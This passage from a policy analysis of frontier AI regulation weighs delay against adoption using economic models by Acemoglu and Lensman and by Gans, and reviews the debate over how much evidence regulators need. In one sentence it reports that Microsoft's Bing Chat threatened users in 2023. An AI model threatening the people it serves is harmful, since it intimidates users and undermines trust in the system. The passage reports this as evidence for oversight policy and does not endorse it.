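With the smaller harm, waiting is better only if the decision is permanent and research can reveal the danger. With the larger harm, waiting is better unless both the government can stop the system later and only use will reveal the danger. If the first visible sign of a system's danger is the catastrophe itself, the system belongs in the rows marked "No", even if the government could switch it off afterwards.

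The example assumes that waiting causes no permanent loss, but the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. If a one-year ban had more than a 50 percent chance of permanently losing the benefits, perhaps because the developers had left the country, allowing the system now would be better even in the case that most favours waiting (the table's first row, a harm of 40).

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. In their illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. If it does, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years.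 The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where the potential harm is smallest and expand slowly. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should sometimes be slower when a technology improves faster. In their model, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, but almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and a short delay matters less when most of the gains lie far in the future. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. They also find that temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors can be better than no regulation. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is closer to a temporary ban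 than to a supervised trial.

They assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Gans shows that if regulators instead learn only from real use, and can reverse adoption, the chance to learn becomes a reason to adopt faster. If adoption is permanent, a regulator who would otherwise have allowed the technology everywhere should still hold back somewhat.

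A partial release limits what society is stuck with if the system proves dangerous. In the invented example, suppose that the harm is 40, the decision is permanent, only use reveals the danger, and the chance of discovering it in the first year equals the share of places that use the system. Allowing the system in two-thirds of places is then worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for allowing it everywhere and 2 for waiting.

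Neither model settles the question for frontier AI. Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and associates catastrophic risk with future, more general AI. Acemoglu and Lensman model a single economy, so they cannot show what happens if developers move abroad. Both models also assume that learning about a technology without adopting it is safe, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that studying a frontier model can cause harm.

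### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The dispute over how much evidence a government needs began before the California report. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Governor Newsom used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047 that September, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

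Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that the available evidence is biased towards familiar, easily measured harms. Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Much AI research depends on the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues also complained that the article did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The article was later updated with a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

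Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. By this reasoning, Newsom's appeal to evidence counted against the ban in SB 1047 but not against the audits and incident reports in the same bill.

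Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including outside risk assessments, reports on how people use models after release, and incident reporting. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI. Developers might object that such measures are burdensome and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this, and that if policymakers go further because of what they learn, evidence-based policy is working as it should. They probably understate the burden on governments, which need skilled staff to use the information.

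By mid-2025 the two sides had moved closer together. The California report does not limit evidence to observed harm, and it also recommends policies that generate more evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) treat disagreement among experts as a reason to produce evidence faster. Neither side argues for banning frontier development, so this is largely a dispute among people who would monitor first.

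The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. The California report advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues think that forecasts of marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative, so a government that insisted on establishing it first might never act. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped the company delay regulation and later regretted it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green thought that laws should rest on what is reasonable in the circumstances. His standard is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much evidence a reasonable government would want before banning something valuable.

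### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most of the claims in the two arguments are about facts, and better evidence could settle some of them.

| Disputed fact | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Can legislators define the danger? | Whether independent evaluators agree on which models cross a given line |
| Are early rules hard to undo? | How often legislatures have amended or repealed technology laws within a few years |
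| Do warnings come before irreversible harm? | Complete records of near misses, including those that companies have not published |
| Do regulators act on warnings? | The time between incident reports and orders |
| Can inspectors find breaches? | Exercises in which one team hides a training run and another looks for it |
| Does development move elsewhere? | Where developers, staff and computing clusters go after one government tightens its rules |

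Some of this evidence may come too late to help. An exercise with a hidden training run could take place next year, but nobody can repeatedly test whether warnings come before a catastrophe.

Weighing the benefits lost against the harm avoided is partly a question of values, because people can agree on every number and still disagree about what to do. In the invented example with a harm of 40, suppose the decision is permanent and the danger can be discovered only by using the system. Allowing the system now gives an 80 percent chance of gaining 20 over two years and a 20 percent chance of losing 60. Someone who cares only about the average result, a gain of 4, would allow it, while someone who thinks a government should not take a one-in-five chance of a disaster would refuse. No further measurement would show that either was mistaken. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society cares only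 about averages, but acknowledge that the degree of risk aversion greatly affects the trade-off.

The camps may also give different weight to patients who are ill today, whom faster development might save, and people not yet born, whom slower development might protect. Even someone who values both groups equally has to decide whether a government may help some people by exposing others to a danger they did not choose.

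The two camps care about consent and freedom apart from any calculation of harm. The signatories of the superintelligence statement also require public support, so proof of safety would not be enough for them if the public still objected. Someone who shares Dickinson's permissive default might oppose a ban even if they expected it to do slightly more good than harm.
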